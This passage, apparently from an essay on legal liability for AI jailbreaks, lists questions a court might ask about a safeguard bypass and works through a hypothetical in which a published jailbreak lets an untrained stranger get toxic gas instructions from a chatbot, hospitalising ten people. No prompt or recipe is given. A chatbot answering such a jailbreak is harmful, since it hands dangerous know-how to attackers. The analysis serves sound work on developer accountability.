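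### Questions to ask about a bypass

Unless legislators or courts adopt strict liability, a judge will have to consider effort together with the other evidence. A judge or regulator could put these questions about a bypass, in this order:

1. Did the chatbot's answer make a difference, or would the attacker have done the same harm without it?
2. How much effort did the bypass take to find, and how much to reuse, counting only effort aimed at the bypass?
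3. Which attackers should the safeguard have stopped, and was this person one of them?
4. Did the developer know about the bypass, or would ordinary testing or a working system for reports have revealed it?
5. How long did the developer have to respond, and how quickly could somebody have used the bypass to cause harm?
6. What would have closed it, what would that have cost the company and its honest users, and were competitors already doing it?
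7. If the developer was at fault, how obvious was the danger and how cheap was the fix?

The first question comes early because answering "no" ends most injury cases, though a regulator might continue without an injury. The last question matters only for punitive damages or the size of a fine.

Suppose the specialists post their five-week jailbreak on 1 March. A researcher reports it to the company two days later, but nobody reads the report. On 30 March a stranger with no technical training pastes in the prompt and gets instructions for the toxic gas within 15 minutes. He uses them, and ten people go to hospital. The company's engineers could have trained a filter against the jailbreak in two days. The filter would have cost \$200,000 a year and blocked very few harmless requests.

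The stranger had already tried two other chatbots, which refused, and he had no idea how to make the gas himself, so the answer probably made a difference. The jailbreak took about 200 hours to find, but he needed only 15 minutes to reuse it. The company had said in its safety case that its safeguards should stop people with no technical training, and he had none.

The company can't plead ignorance, because it would have known about the jailbreak on 3 March if somebody had read the report. It then had 27 days to act, while anyone could get the recipe in minutes. On the earlier invented figures, publication raised the expected harm by about \$8,000 a day, so the delay exposed the public to more than \$200,000 in expected losses. The company could have installed the new filter by the middle of March, even after spending a week checking that it didn't block honest chemists. The filter would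 have cost far less than the \$3 million a year in harm that the published jailbreak was likely to cause.

The company was therefore at fault, even though specialists had needed five weeks to bypass its safeguards. An unread report probably isn't enough for punitive damages in California, but the victims would have a much stronger claim if a senior manager had read the report and postponed the filter to save money. If the stranger had used the jailbreak on 4 March, the company would barely have had time to respond. The case would then depend on whether the company should have installed the filter before anyone published the jailbreak, and those five weeks would be some of its best evidence that it had taken reasonable care.
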